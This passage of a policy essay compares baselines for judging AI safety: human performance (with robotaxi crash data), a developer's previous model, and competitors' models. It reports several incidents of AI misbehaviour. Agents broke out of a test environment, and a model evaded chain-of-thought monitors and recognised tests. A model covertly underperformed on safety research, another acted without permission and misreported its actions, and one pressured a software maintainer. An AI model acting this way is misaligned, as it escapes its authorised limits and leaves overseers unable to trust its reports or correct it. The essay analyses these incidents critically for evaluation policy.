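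Better electronics could not prevent every accident in these statistics. STRMTG therefore tells designers to subtract accidents caused by mechanical failures or by human and organisational mistakes, and those the vehicle could not reasonably avoid, such as being hit from behind while waiting at a red light. If experts put the subtracted share at 30%, the target for the electronics in a city shuttle falls from 5.68 × 10⁻⁹ to about 4.0 × 10⁻⁹. The test for whether an accident was avoidable is again whether a careful and competent driver could have avoided it. Experts estimate the share at first, and the operator then has to check their estimate against experience in service.

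STRMTG also warns that these are averages. A shuttle that meets its target overall may still be dangerous at one junction, and the designer has to deal with that junction separately, for instance by changing its layout. (Proving that a fleet meets such a target takes several times the distance in the table.)

### What robotaxis have shown

Driverless taxis offer the best evidence so far on whether a machine can beat a human baseline in ordinary use. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study from Waymo's own research programme, examined 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel. Its human baseline comes from police crash reports and mileage data for the same kinds of vehicles and roads in the same places. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with any injury,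 a serious injury and an airbag deployment. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87 to 99%). None of the eleven types of crash was significantly more common for Waymo's cars.

Waymo has since applied the same method to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human baseline of 3.77. The rate of crashes with a serious injury or death was 95% lower.

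The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, has checked the claim independently. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. They counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and found 68% fewer per mile than among human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The results varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives crash rates 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes to count.

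The French factor of 0.2 amounts to an 80% reduction. If American regulators applied it, Waymo would narrowly pass on injury crashes and fail on police-reportable ones. The average driver is a much easier standard, and Waymo meets it for both types of crash.

#### What people dispute about the figures

The most basic difficulty is that people and companies do not report the same crashes. IIHS estimates that human drivers do not report about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes, often to protect their insurance premiums. Robotaxi companies have had to report even minor scrapes. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes, assuming that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that adjustment, the human baseline would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. The adjustment increases Waymo's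 lead and would determine whether it met a French-style target.

Empty cars are another problem for the comparison, because having nobody inside to injure has little to do with how well a car drives. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 28% of driverless vehicles' crashes injured somebody, compared with 66% for human-driven vehicles. About half of the driverless vehicles were empty, and among those with a passenger the share was 44%. Jang therefore attributes about 42% of the gap to empty vehicles. Empty trips also add to the mileage by which a company divides its crashes, and a rate per passenger trip would account for that.

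Jang's comparison concerns the severity of crashes and cannot show how often they happen, so it does not overturn the automated vehicles' lower crash rates per mile. Another of Jang's results supports those lower rates. In the more serious rear-end crashes, human drivers hit the vehicle in front as often as they were hit from behind, while automated vehicles hit the vehicle in front only about an eighth as often as they were hit from behind.

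Almost all of the good evidence on robotaxi safety is about Waymo. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that other operators do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. The claim that robotaxis are safer than people therefore applies to Waymo, in the cities and weather where it drives.

People also dispute which drivers belong in the baseline. Drivers of the newest cars are a harder baseline to beat than all drivers, because their cars have better safety equipment. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring automated cars, summarises a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo's bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for all drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of the newest cars, a lead so large that the choice between the two baselines hardly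 matters.

Professional drivers have proved harder to use as a benchmark. The group Impact NYC argued that Waymo's cars have a higher rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths than New York's taxis and other hired cars, despite having fewer injury crashes overall. Miller (2026), who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, flatly rejects the finding. Any comparison between cities calls for caution because, in Waymo's data, human drivers in San Francisco have almost four times as many serious-injury crashes per mile as those in Phoenix. A comparison that ignores location may therefore reflect differences between streets more than between drivers. Waymo says that no public data allow a proper comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

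### Two opposite uses in frontier AI

Developers compare frontier models with people for two reasons. A company that wants to give a job to a model needs to know whether the model is at least as good as the people who do it now. Someone worried about misuse needs to know whether the model has become better than the people whose limited skill or numbers used to contain a danger.

AI companies may want models to do safety research, which includes deciding which research proposals deserve attention. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this judgment by giving models pairs of proposals and asking them to pick the one that an experienced researcher preferred. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the best of the models tested in August 2026, was right 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for experienced researchers. Almost all the others were statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss.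 With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about 10 percentage points, but Fable 5 would still be behind the researchers. On this evidence, a safety team should not leave a model alone to choose the team's projects.

Matching human performance is not reassuring when the skill is persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinion on a British policy issue, had them chat by text with a human or an AI that argued for one side, and then asked for their opinion again. The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some later returned after practising against the AI that had beaten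 them. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (percentage points) | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

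The AI beat all five groups. In another experiment, it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to give real money to charity. The experiments used models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are no longer the most capable.

The length and speed of the AI's replies mattered more than the choice of opponent. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. That is the fair comparison for judging skill at argument, but the unrestricted model is the right one to test for danger, because nobody running an influence campaign would slow it down.

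Outperforming people at persuasion is a warning sign, but it does not measure the harm a model could do. The AI's effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, when the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The harm from a campaign would also depend on how many people it could draw into long conversations with strangers.

Comparing a model with a stronger human makes the test stricter when a company is deciding whether to delegate work to the model, but laxer when the company is watching for danger, because the warning comes later. A developer that always used the best expert as its baseline would look rigorous, yet it might not raise the alarm until its model had been outperforming ordinary fraudsters for a year.

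### How good the human figures are

Judging models against humans depends on measuring human performance properly. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei et al., 2025) reviewed 115 published human baselines and found that their methods were generally neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support claims that models outperform people. Its checklist covers who took part, how researchers recruited them, whether people and models did the same tasks under comparable conditions, and how uncertain the results are.

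The persuasion study shows how much the result depends on who is recruited. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over random members of the public was twice as large as its lead over coached debaters. A cheaper study might have tested only the public and reported the larger lead.

For subjective work, the meaning of human performance can be unclear. Baig and colleagues asked ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to score proposals from 1 to 5. Before any discussion, one researcher's preferences matched another's only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals where one researcher felt strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart.

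The 77% figure is an estimate of how often other researchers agree with those selected judgements. Baig and colleagues often had to combine scores from two people to get it, because no single other researcher had seen both proposals. Where one had, agreement was 83%, but that covers only 50 of the 92 pairs. The comparison with Fable 5 therefore concerns cases where an expert had a clear preference. It doesn't show that experts are reliable across the full range of proposals, and the 53% suggests they are not.

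Low human agreement can also make a model look better than it is. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), the human agreement rate is 61%, and models trained on experts' preferences exceed it. Such a model has learned from many people, which evens out their individual quirks, so it can predict a scientist's preferences better than a colleague can without having better scientific judgement than either.

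*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems plan experiments, has one of the more careful human baselines. Its 24 paid experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and each spent 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same time and computing budget as the AI systems, and the best human attempt became the baseline.

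This standard is harder to beat than it sounds because it uses the best expert attempt. If two experts and a model are equally good and their results vary at random, the model comes first only one time in three. With four experts, it comes first one time in five. That margin is sensible for a company deciding whether to hand research over to a model, but as a warning sign it would again come late.

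### Too low a bar?

Some critics reject the premise that society accepts the human error rate. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) treats "safer than humans" as better than nothing but still unlivable, and points out that drivers die at ten times the rate of public transport passengers. People can tolerate a death toll without endorsing it. Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* notes that people also judge deaths differently when a computer was driving.

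This is a good argument for raising the standard over time and building better public transport, but a weaker one for refusing a robotaxi that is safer than the driver it would replace, because refusing it leaves that driver on the road. The French target partly answers the criticism, since the 0.2 factor includes a policy goal well beyond current human performance.

### Copies of one model

Different doctors make different mistakes, but copies of a model can all make the same one. Suppose a doctor and a model each miss a certain diagnosis in 2% of cases. Two doctors who err independently would both miss it in 0.04% of cases (0.02 × 0.02). Two copies of the model with the same blind spot would both miss it in 2% of cases, fifty times as often, so the second copy's opinion would add nothing. Comparing one doctor with one model would not reveal this difference, because their individual error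 rates are the same.

Defenders of the human baseline can partly answer this objection by comparing whole arrangements, with a doctor plus an independent second opinion as the reference. Robotaxis also show that evidence from many copies of one system can still be useful. Waymo's cars share their software, so the company's figures already include the effects of any common fault that has caused crashes. Those figures can't rule out a fault that the next software update puts into every car on the same day. A staged release limits how many copies such a fault can reach before someone notices it.

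The objection about scale is harder to answer. Larch 2's total errors rose while its error rate fell, and a comparison with humans does not show how much total harm is acceptable.

### Hazards with no human counterpart

In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman about 20 feet after a human driver in another car had hit her. Most human drivers would probably have realised that someone was under the car. Average crash rates are a poor guide to failures like this because human drivers rarely make them.

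STRMTG deals with such hazards one at a time. For a fire in a vehicle with no staff on board, it suggests comparing the shuttle with a driverless metro, where alarms go to a control centre and the train stops automatically. The human driver remains the reference for collisions. A developer of frontier models could divide its assessment in the same way, using lawyers as the baseline for errors in contracts and a different baseline for theft of the model's weights, because a lawyer can't be copied and run in large numbers.

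Waymo doesn't treat the comparison with human drivers as sufficient for release. It decides whether new software is safe enough through a separate safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and presents its crash data as a check after release. Crash data can't inform the release decision because they don't exist for a new version until the cars are on the road.

### When people work with AI

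The human baseline also changes over time. Drivers of new cars already have automatic braking and lane assistance, and scientists and programmers use AI every day. Unaided people are therefore an increasingly outdated standard for comparison.

Working with a machine does not always make people perform better. IIHS notes that supervising a partly automated car is monotonous, that attention fades, and that many drivers trust the system too much. Even a careful driver may become less careful after an hour with nothing to do. The elite debaters wrote longer messages and made more factual claims after practising with the AI, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

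The choice of human baseline also depends on the decision. An employer considering whether to replace a team should compare the model with the team as it works now, including its AI tools, which is what the model would displace. For a warning about dangerous abilities, unaided people are the better reference. If they used AI, their performance would improve with every new model and the warning might never be triggered. Some baselines mix the two. In *TasteVal*, the experts had to design their experiments and interpret the results without AI, but Claude Opus 4.8 wrote their code, as it did for the AI systems under test. If a future version gives the experts a better coding model, their scores may rise even though their own judgement has stayed the same.

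## The case for judging a model against its predecessor

Good data on human performance is expensive to collect and goes out of date. But a developer always has its previous model and can run any test on it, with safeguards on or off.

The predecessor also has a record of use, complaints and attempted abuse, so its developer knows roughly what a given test score has meant in practice. Suppose Larch 1 complied with 1% of the jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) in a standard test, and after release its developer closed about 20 accounts a month for serious misuse. If Larch 2 complies with 3% in the same test, the developer should expect more misuse than before, but without Larch 1 for comparison it would have little idea whether 3% was a lot.

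Comparison can also cancel out errors in the testing. No test catches every failure, so

measured failure rate = share of failures the test catches × true failure rate.

If a test catches 60% of each model's serious errors, it will measure Larch 1's true rate of 4 per 10,000 tasks as 2.4 and Larch 2's rate of 2 as 1.2. Both figures are too low, but their ratio is correct. A developer that compared the 1.2 with a fixed limit of 1.5 would wrongly pass a model whose true rate is 2.

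Comparing a new model with its predecessor lets the developer see before release whether anything has got worse. The cause of any decline is probably something that changed between the two models, which narrows the search. Software engineers have long worked in the same way, rerunning old tests on each new version of a program to check that nothing has broken. The comparison is also relevant to existing customers, because the new model usually replaces the old one in the product they use.

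### Side-by-side results

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol, until then its most advanced public model. Seetharaman describes an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident led to one of the tests used in the comparison, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Sol did this 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did.

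Other results got worse. Developers monitor models partly by reading their chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for Astra reports that the model could evade these monitors, mostly in tests where researchers told it to try. OpenAI still found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. The newsletter Transformer quotes an OpenAI safety researcher, Tomek Korbak, as "deeply worried" by the decline in monitorability, because the company has no good substitute for reading the chain of thought.

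A system card can also report that a new model behaves worse than the old one. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6* lists, among the most important things to know about the model, a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. OpenAI still released the model. The comparison showed the regression but did not establish how large a regression would be acceptable.

Government testers make similar comparisons. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute then replayed the scenario with other models and published the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested.

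### When the newer model recognises the test

That last finding weakens the argument that the test's errors cancel out. They cancel only if the test catches the same share of failures in both models. Suppose Larch 2's true error rate is 6 per 10,000, but it often detects that it is being tested and behaves well, so the test catches only 20% of its errors. Its measured rate is again 1.2, against 2.4 for Larch 1. Larch 2 then appears to have half its predecessor's error rate when its true rate is 50% higher.

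Astra may have this problem. Transformer reports that references to being tested appeared much more often in Astra's chain of thought than in Sol's, and that the true rate of test awareness may be higher still, because Astra puts less of its reasoning into words. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access, concluded that this made its tests much less informative.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, makes the same criticism of what it calls OpenAI's headline evidence, apparently the comparison that gave 48% and 0%. In that test, OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted a second "flag", the token that proves success, in the software surrounding the test. A model that suspects a trap would leave the flag alone, whatever it would do elsewhere. The post gives good reasons not to read the drop from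 48% to zero as an equal drop in risk, though it doesn't show that Astra behaves worse than Sol in real use.

Design changes can also make a model harder to compare with its predecessor. Astra uses a new technique called recurrent depth, and OpenAI attributes little or none of the lost monitorability to it. The LessWrong review *GPT-6 Astra* doubts this. If the doubt is justified, the chain of thought reveals less about Astra than about Sol, and the same monitoring result means different things for the two models.

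Running the same test on both models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, but a developer can reduce these problems by adding evidence from outside staged tests, such as samples of real use during a limited release.

### When a new model needs a full assessment

Thorough testing takes weeks, and companies change their models often. Safety frameworks therefore need a rule for deciding when a model differs enough from the last one to require full testing.

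Early frameworks timed new evaluations by the growth in "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, aimed for one at every sixfold increase, and Anthropic's policy of October 2024 used a fourfold increase. Nobody had derived these numbers from a measured relationship between compute and danger, which helps explain why they differ so much.

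The choice of baseline model matters as much as the size of the ratio. If three successive models each had three times the effective compute of the last, and the developer compared each only with the one before, none would reach a fourfold trigger. Yet the total increase would be 27-fold. Anthropic measured from the last model that had gone through a comprehensive assessment, so the second model, with nine times that model's effective compute, would have triggered a new one. Its policy also set a limit of six months' worth of accumulated improvements after training. The additionality rule on European railways has a similar purpose.

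By contrast, the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires a company that signs it to carry out a full risk assessment before putting any covered model on the market, however small the difference from the last one. The company may reuse parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. Between these assessments, it runs lighter tests at points it chooses, based on factors such as elapsed time, training compute or wider user access.

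After release, the company has to redo the assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. The Code's examples include:

- a material change in what the model can do or tends to do, for instance after more training or with new tools;
- a material change in how people use it;
- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one;
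- better test methods, or evidence that the old tests did not reflect real use.

If the company deliberately changes a model in a way that triggers a new assessment, it must finish that assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with a few exceptions. The triggers for a new assessment cover much more than compute, and can include an incident at another company. However, because they are defined with words like "material", the company makes the first judgement about whether one has been met, much as a railway company first decides whether its own change is significant.

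### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The Code also lets a company do less work on a model that is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. This is the closest thing in AI regulation to a rail reference system. The Code is voluntary, and its drafters describe it in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page as one way to comply with the AI Act's duties for the most advanced models. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have those duties.

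The company first needs a "safe reference model". A model can serve as one if it meets three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out in July 2025, or the company has completed the full assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent its report to the AI Office.
2. The company has enough insight into the model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the company's own models. It makes the same assumption about another company's model only if the company has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
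3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The company then compares the new model with the reference. The new model counts as similarly safe or safer if:

1. after identifying the risks, the company does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the harm could come about;
2. the new model scores no higher than the reference on all relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, though the company may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk;
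3. no known difference between the models could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased.

The company must allow a wide enough safety margin for uncertainty, such as measurement error, and explain in its report to the AI Office how it meets every condition. Each comparison covers one version of a model and one kind of risk, so a model can qualify on manipulation and fail on cyberattacks. The Code names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

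| Normal duty | If the model is similarly safe or safer |
|---|---|
| Independent outside experts evaluate the model for the risk (unless the company cannot find qualified ones) | no outside evaluation needed for that risk |
| Outside evaluators get free access after release, including to a version with minimal safeguards | no such access needed for that risk |
| The company updates its report on its most capable models at least every six months | no six-monthly update, if the model qualifies on every identified risk |
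| The company publishes a summary of its report where this helps to assess or reduce the risk | no summary needed |
| The company publishes a summary of its safety framework on the same basis | no summary needed, if all of its models qualify |

The company still has to identify the risks, run the benchmarks and write the report, so most of the savings come from less outside scrutiny. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template that companies can adapt, has a section for models of this kind.

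The benchmark condition rules out most flagship releases. Larch 2 could not qualify on cyberattacks with Larch 1 as its reference, because it helps more than twice as many novices break in. GPT-6 Astra could not have qualified against GPT-5.6 Sol either. OpenAI found that Sol could discover pieces of an attack but could not carry one out from start to finish against well-defended targets, so it fell short of the Critical level that Astra later reached. The provision is more useful for a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model. A "Larch 2 Mini" that had the same safeguards as Larch 2 and scored lower on everything relevant would be a natural candidate.

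If a reference model later loses its status, perhaps because an incident shows that its risks were unacceptable, the company has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped. That is a long time in an industry where OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in less than three months.

The wording also seems to limit chains of comparisons. A new reference model must have completed the full assessment, so a model that skipped parts of it because it was similarly safe to its own reference model arguably cannot be the reference for the next one.

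### A fault the predecessor did not have

OpenAI staff noticed that GPT-6 Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles when they used it for safety research. The company investigated by presenting matched coding tasks as either safety research or research to make models more capable. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. Astra didn't tell its users that it was doing worse work.

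GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. If the safety versions of the tasks had been harder, Sol should have done worse on them too. The comparison therefore makes it much more likely that the problem lay in Astra. OpenAI also found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, though it could not identify the exact cause.

The drop was associated with Astra's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI accepts that openly refusing many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would arguably have been right, but it objects to the concealment, which its monitors mostly missed.

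This is good evidence that the predecessor is a useful baseline, but it counts against the claim that any worsening shows up at once, because OpenAI published the finding two months after launching Astra. A comparison reveals a new fault only if someone has thought of a test for it, and a test suite built around the old model's faults can easily miss the new model's.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

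In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had regressed in two areas compared with its predecessor, presumably GPT-6 Astra. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

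OpenAI seems to have used the comparison with the predecessor to find the problem, and a separate safety standard to decide that it was serious enough to stop the release. Jain also said that the model wasn't reliable enough to release safely, and Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes the company as saying that the model fell short of the bar for safety.

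The sequence of OpenAI's models suggests the same thing.

| Step | What OpenAI compared | Result for the newer model | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 | going beyond the user's intent in coding | worse | released |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | going beyond the authorised target | better (48% to 0%) | released |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | how well monitors can detect misbehaviour | worse | released |
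| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | quality of work on safety research | worse | found after launch |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.1 Astra | honesty about its actions, asking for permission | worse | shelved |

GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.1 Astra were both worse than their predecessors at staying within their instructions, but OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and shelved Astra. Astra's regression may have been larger, and it came with more deception. OpenAI may also have tightened its standard. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused some training for two weeks and strengthened its alignment thresholds, the scores a model must reach on tests of whether it does what people want. It held back some larger training runs for longer, until they met new safety and security requirements.

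### Claude Mythos Preview and the trend

Sometimes the worry is how much a model has improved. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because it was much better at hacking than its predecessors. Those organisations could use it to secure their software.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, which would have reached the same level around November 2026. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

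Comparing a model with its predecessor is different from comparing it with the trend. Suppose each new model in a series has gained 10 points on a hacking test, and the latest gains 25. It is 25 points above its predecessor but only 15 above the trend. The 15 points matter to people who defend computer networks, because they show how much preparation time the defenders have lost. The 25 points are more relevant to the release decision, because an attacker would benefit from all of them. Even a model that improves exactly as expected can be more dangerous than anything already on the market.

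Anthropic later found a way to release a model of this class. In June it launched Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026). If the safeguards correctly identify those requests, users should get no more help with them than the weaker model can give.

### Was the predecessor ever acceptable?

A new model can be better than its predecessor and still be bad. If Astra had gone beyond its authorised target in 24% of cases, half Sol's rate, it would have passed a rule of "no worse than the last model", but few companies would want such an agent on their network.

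Sol was a doubtful reference in other ways too. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi concluded from Sol's system card that the model had a lying problem and was too willing to override users' restrictions. That is one critic's reading, but OpenAI itself had reported that GPT-5.6 was worse than GPT-5.5 at keeping to what users intended.

Defenders of the baseline can reply that a reference should have to meet set conditions, as it does in rail. The EU Code mostly follows this approach, but it makes an exception for models that were on the market before July 2025. These can serve as references without ever having gone through the Code's assessment, subject only to the general condition about reasonable grounds for doubt. The exception probably does limited harm, because a new model benefits only if it scores no higher than the old one. But a company cannot learn what risk is acceptable from the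 Code or from any comparison, so somebody must already have decided that for the reference model.

### A record of a few weeks

France normally requires at least two years of good service before a metro can be a reference. GPT-6 Astra had been out for 25 days when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The EU Code sets no minimum period, so a company could use a model as a reference as soon as the AI Office has the model's report.

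Heavy use, however, makes up for a short record when faults are frequent and easy to notice. Larch 1 handles a million tasks a day, so in 25 days it completes 25 million and makes about 10,000 serious errors. Its developer would learn more about common errors in that time than a metro operator learns about derailments in two years.

A short record is much weaker evidence about rare or hidden harm. Someone who uses a model to plan an attack may take months to act, and investigators may take longer to work out that a model was involved. Astra's poor work on safety research was not rare, but the monitors mostly missed it because nothing visibly broke. A developer should therefore give a short record a lot of weight for everyday mistakes and very little for catastrophic misuse.

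### The same behaviour in a more capable model

Suppose a new model disobeys instructions exactly as often as the old one. If it can also break into well-defended systems, each act of disobedience can do more damage. More people may use it as well. Roughly,

total harm = number of tasks × failure rate × average damage per failure.

With ten times the tasks, Larch 2 already makes five times as many serious errors as Larch 1. If each error also did three times the damage, total harm would be 15 times as high. Total harm would stay at Larch 1's level only if the error rate fell to a thirtieth of Larch 1's, from 4 per 10,000 tasks to about 0.13.

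A developer could in principle deal with this by comparing total harm instead of behaviour, but nobody can estimate the average damage well, especially for abilities that no earlier model had. Capability thresholds, such as the one that required OpenAI to strengthen Astra's safeguards, are a cruder solution, because they apply however well a model behaves. The EU Code is stricter still about which models can use its shortcut, since better behaviour does not make up for higher scores on dangerous capabilities. This is sensible, but it means a more capable model with excellent safeguards must go through the same full process as one with poor safeguards.

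### An easier test for careless developers

Suppose two companies are each about to release a model that makes 3 serious errors per 10,000 tasks. If the careful company's last model made 2 and the careless company's made 6, only the careless company's new model passes, and that company can advertise a 50% improvement, although both new models pose the same risk to the public. A company might even gain by rushing out a poor model first, because its successor would then look good.

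One remedy is to compare a new model with the developer's best earlier result on each measure, not just with its latest release. GPT-5.6 was worse than GPT-5.5 at staying within the user's intent, so GPT-6 Astra would have had to match GPT-5.5 on that measure. This stops a company from benefiting from its own regressions and makes a gradual decline over many releases harder. But it may be too strict, because a nearly useless model can do best on one measure, as a model that refuses every request would on staying within the user's intent.

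Even when a model is judged against its company's best earlier result, a company that has never built a safe model has an easier standard to meet. Only a standard from outside the company can remove that advantage.

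## The case for judging a model against what competitors have released

Competitors' models give every developer the same outside standard, whatever its own earlier models were like. Customers will also use those models if a company holds its new one back.

Suppose the developer of Larch 2 delays it for six months to improve its safeguards, while a rival model, Rowan, stays on sale. If the ten million daily tasks meant for Larch 2 go to Rowan instead, the delay makes the public less safe, because Rowan makes 3,000 serious errors a day on those tasks and Larch 2 would make 2,000. The delay also does little to stop intruders, because they can use Rowan, which helps slightly more of them break in. Rowan's less careful developer wins the customers and revenue, hires the best researchers and gains influence over future rules.

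Anthropic argues in the introduction to the July 2026 version of its policy that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went ahead without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also argues that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not yet happened but looks likely enough to prepare for. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls the safety of frontier models a global public good and says that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

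The Larch example supports releasing a model that is safer than its rivals, but not weakening a model's safeguards because the rivals' are weak. If the developer loosened Larch 2's safeguards until its error rate matched Rowan's, taking customers from Rowan would prevent no errors, and the main reason for releasing Larch 2 would be gone. Much of the dispute over competitor baselines is about company policies that allow some loosening of safeguards.

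### Where the argument came from

The idea of marginal risk spread in AI policy through a debate about open-weight models. Users can remove such a model's safeguards, so it might assist with many crimes, but criminals already have search engines, textbooks and other companies' models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a framework for assessing how much risk an open model adds beyond those existing tools.

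*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists its six steps. Here they are applied to Alder, an invented open model that writes convincing scam emails:

1. Specify the threat. A fraudster wants people to click on a link to a fake bank.
2. Analyse the existing risk without open models. Of 1,000 people who see a scam email written with existing tools, 30 click.
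3. Analyse the existing defences. Spam filters stop nine in ten of these emails, so 1,000 emails produce 3 clicks.
4. Present evidence of the marginal risk. In a trial, 36 of 1,000 people who see one of Alder's emails click.
5. Analyse how hard it is to defend against the added risk. If filters still stop nine in ten, clicks rise only from 3 to 3.6. If Alder's emails are so varied that filters stop just eight in ten, clicks rise to 7.2.
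6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The people in the trial may be more alert than the public, and someone may later train Alder to write better scams.

The fifth step can matter more than the fourth. Alder's emails are only 20% more persuasive, but successful scams more than double if those emails also weaken the filters.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that research at the time was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models for misuse such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. They also found that earlier studies had disagreed partly because they covered different steps in assessing that risk and made different assumptions. Their framework organises evidence but doesn't set a limit on acceptable marginal risk. Companies have since used the same kind of comparison to decide which safeguards they need, and that decision requires such a limit.

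The debate on open models has become more cautious about comparisons made at release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) still recommends comparing an open model with existing tools and proprietary models, and notes that most evaluations do not do this systematically. But it warns that such a comparison cannot settle how much harm will follow. If a model like DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China, remains vulnerable to jailbreaks, its better reasoning makes misuse more practical, and users can weaken its protections further with additional training. The framework therefore proposes explicit triggers for new evaluations. It reserves the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring for open models that surpass the best closed ones.

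The case for a competitor baseline is strongest when the competitor has published its model's weights, because they can't be recalled and any dangerous ability in them stays available. A company that only sells access to its model can fix a weak safeguard a week later, and a rival that loosened its own model in the meantime would no longer have that weakness as a justification.

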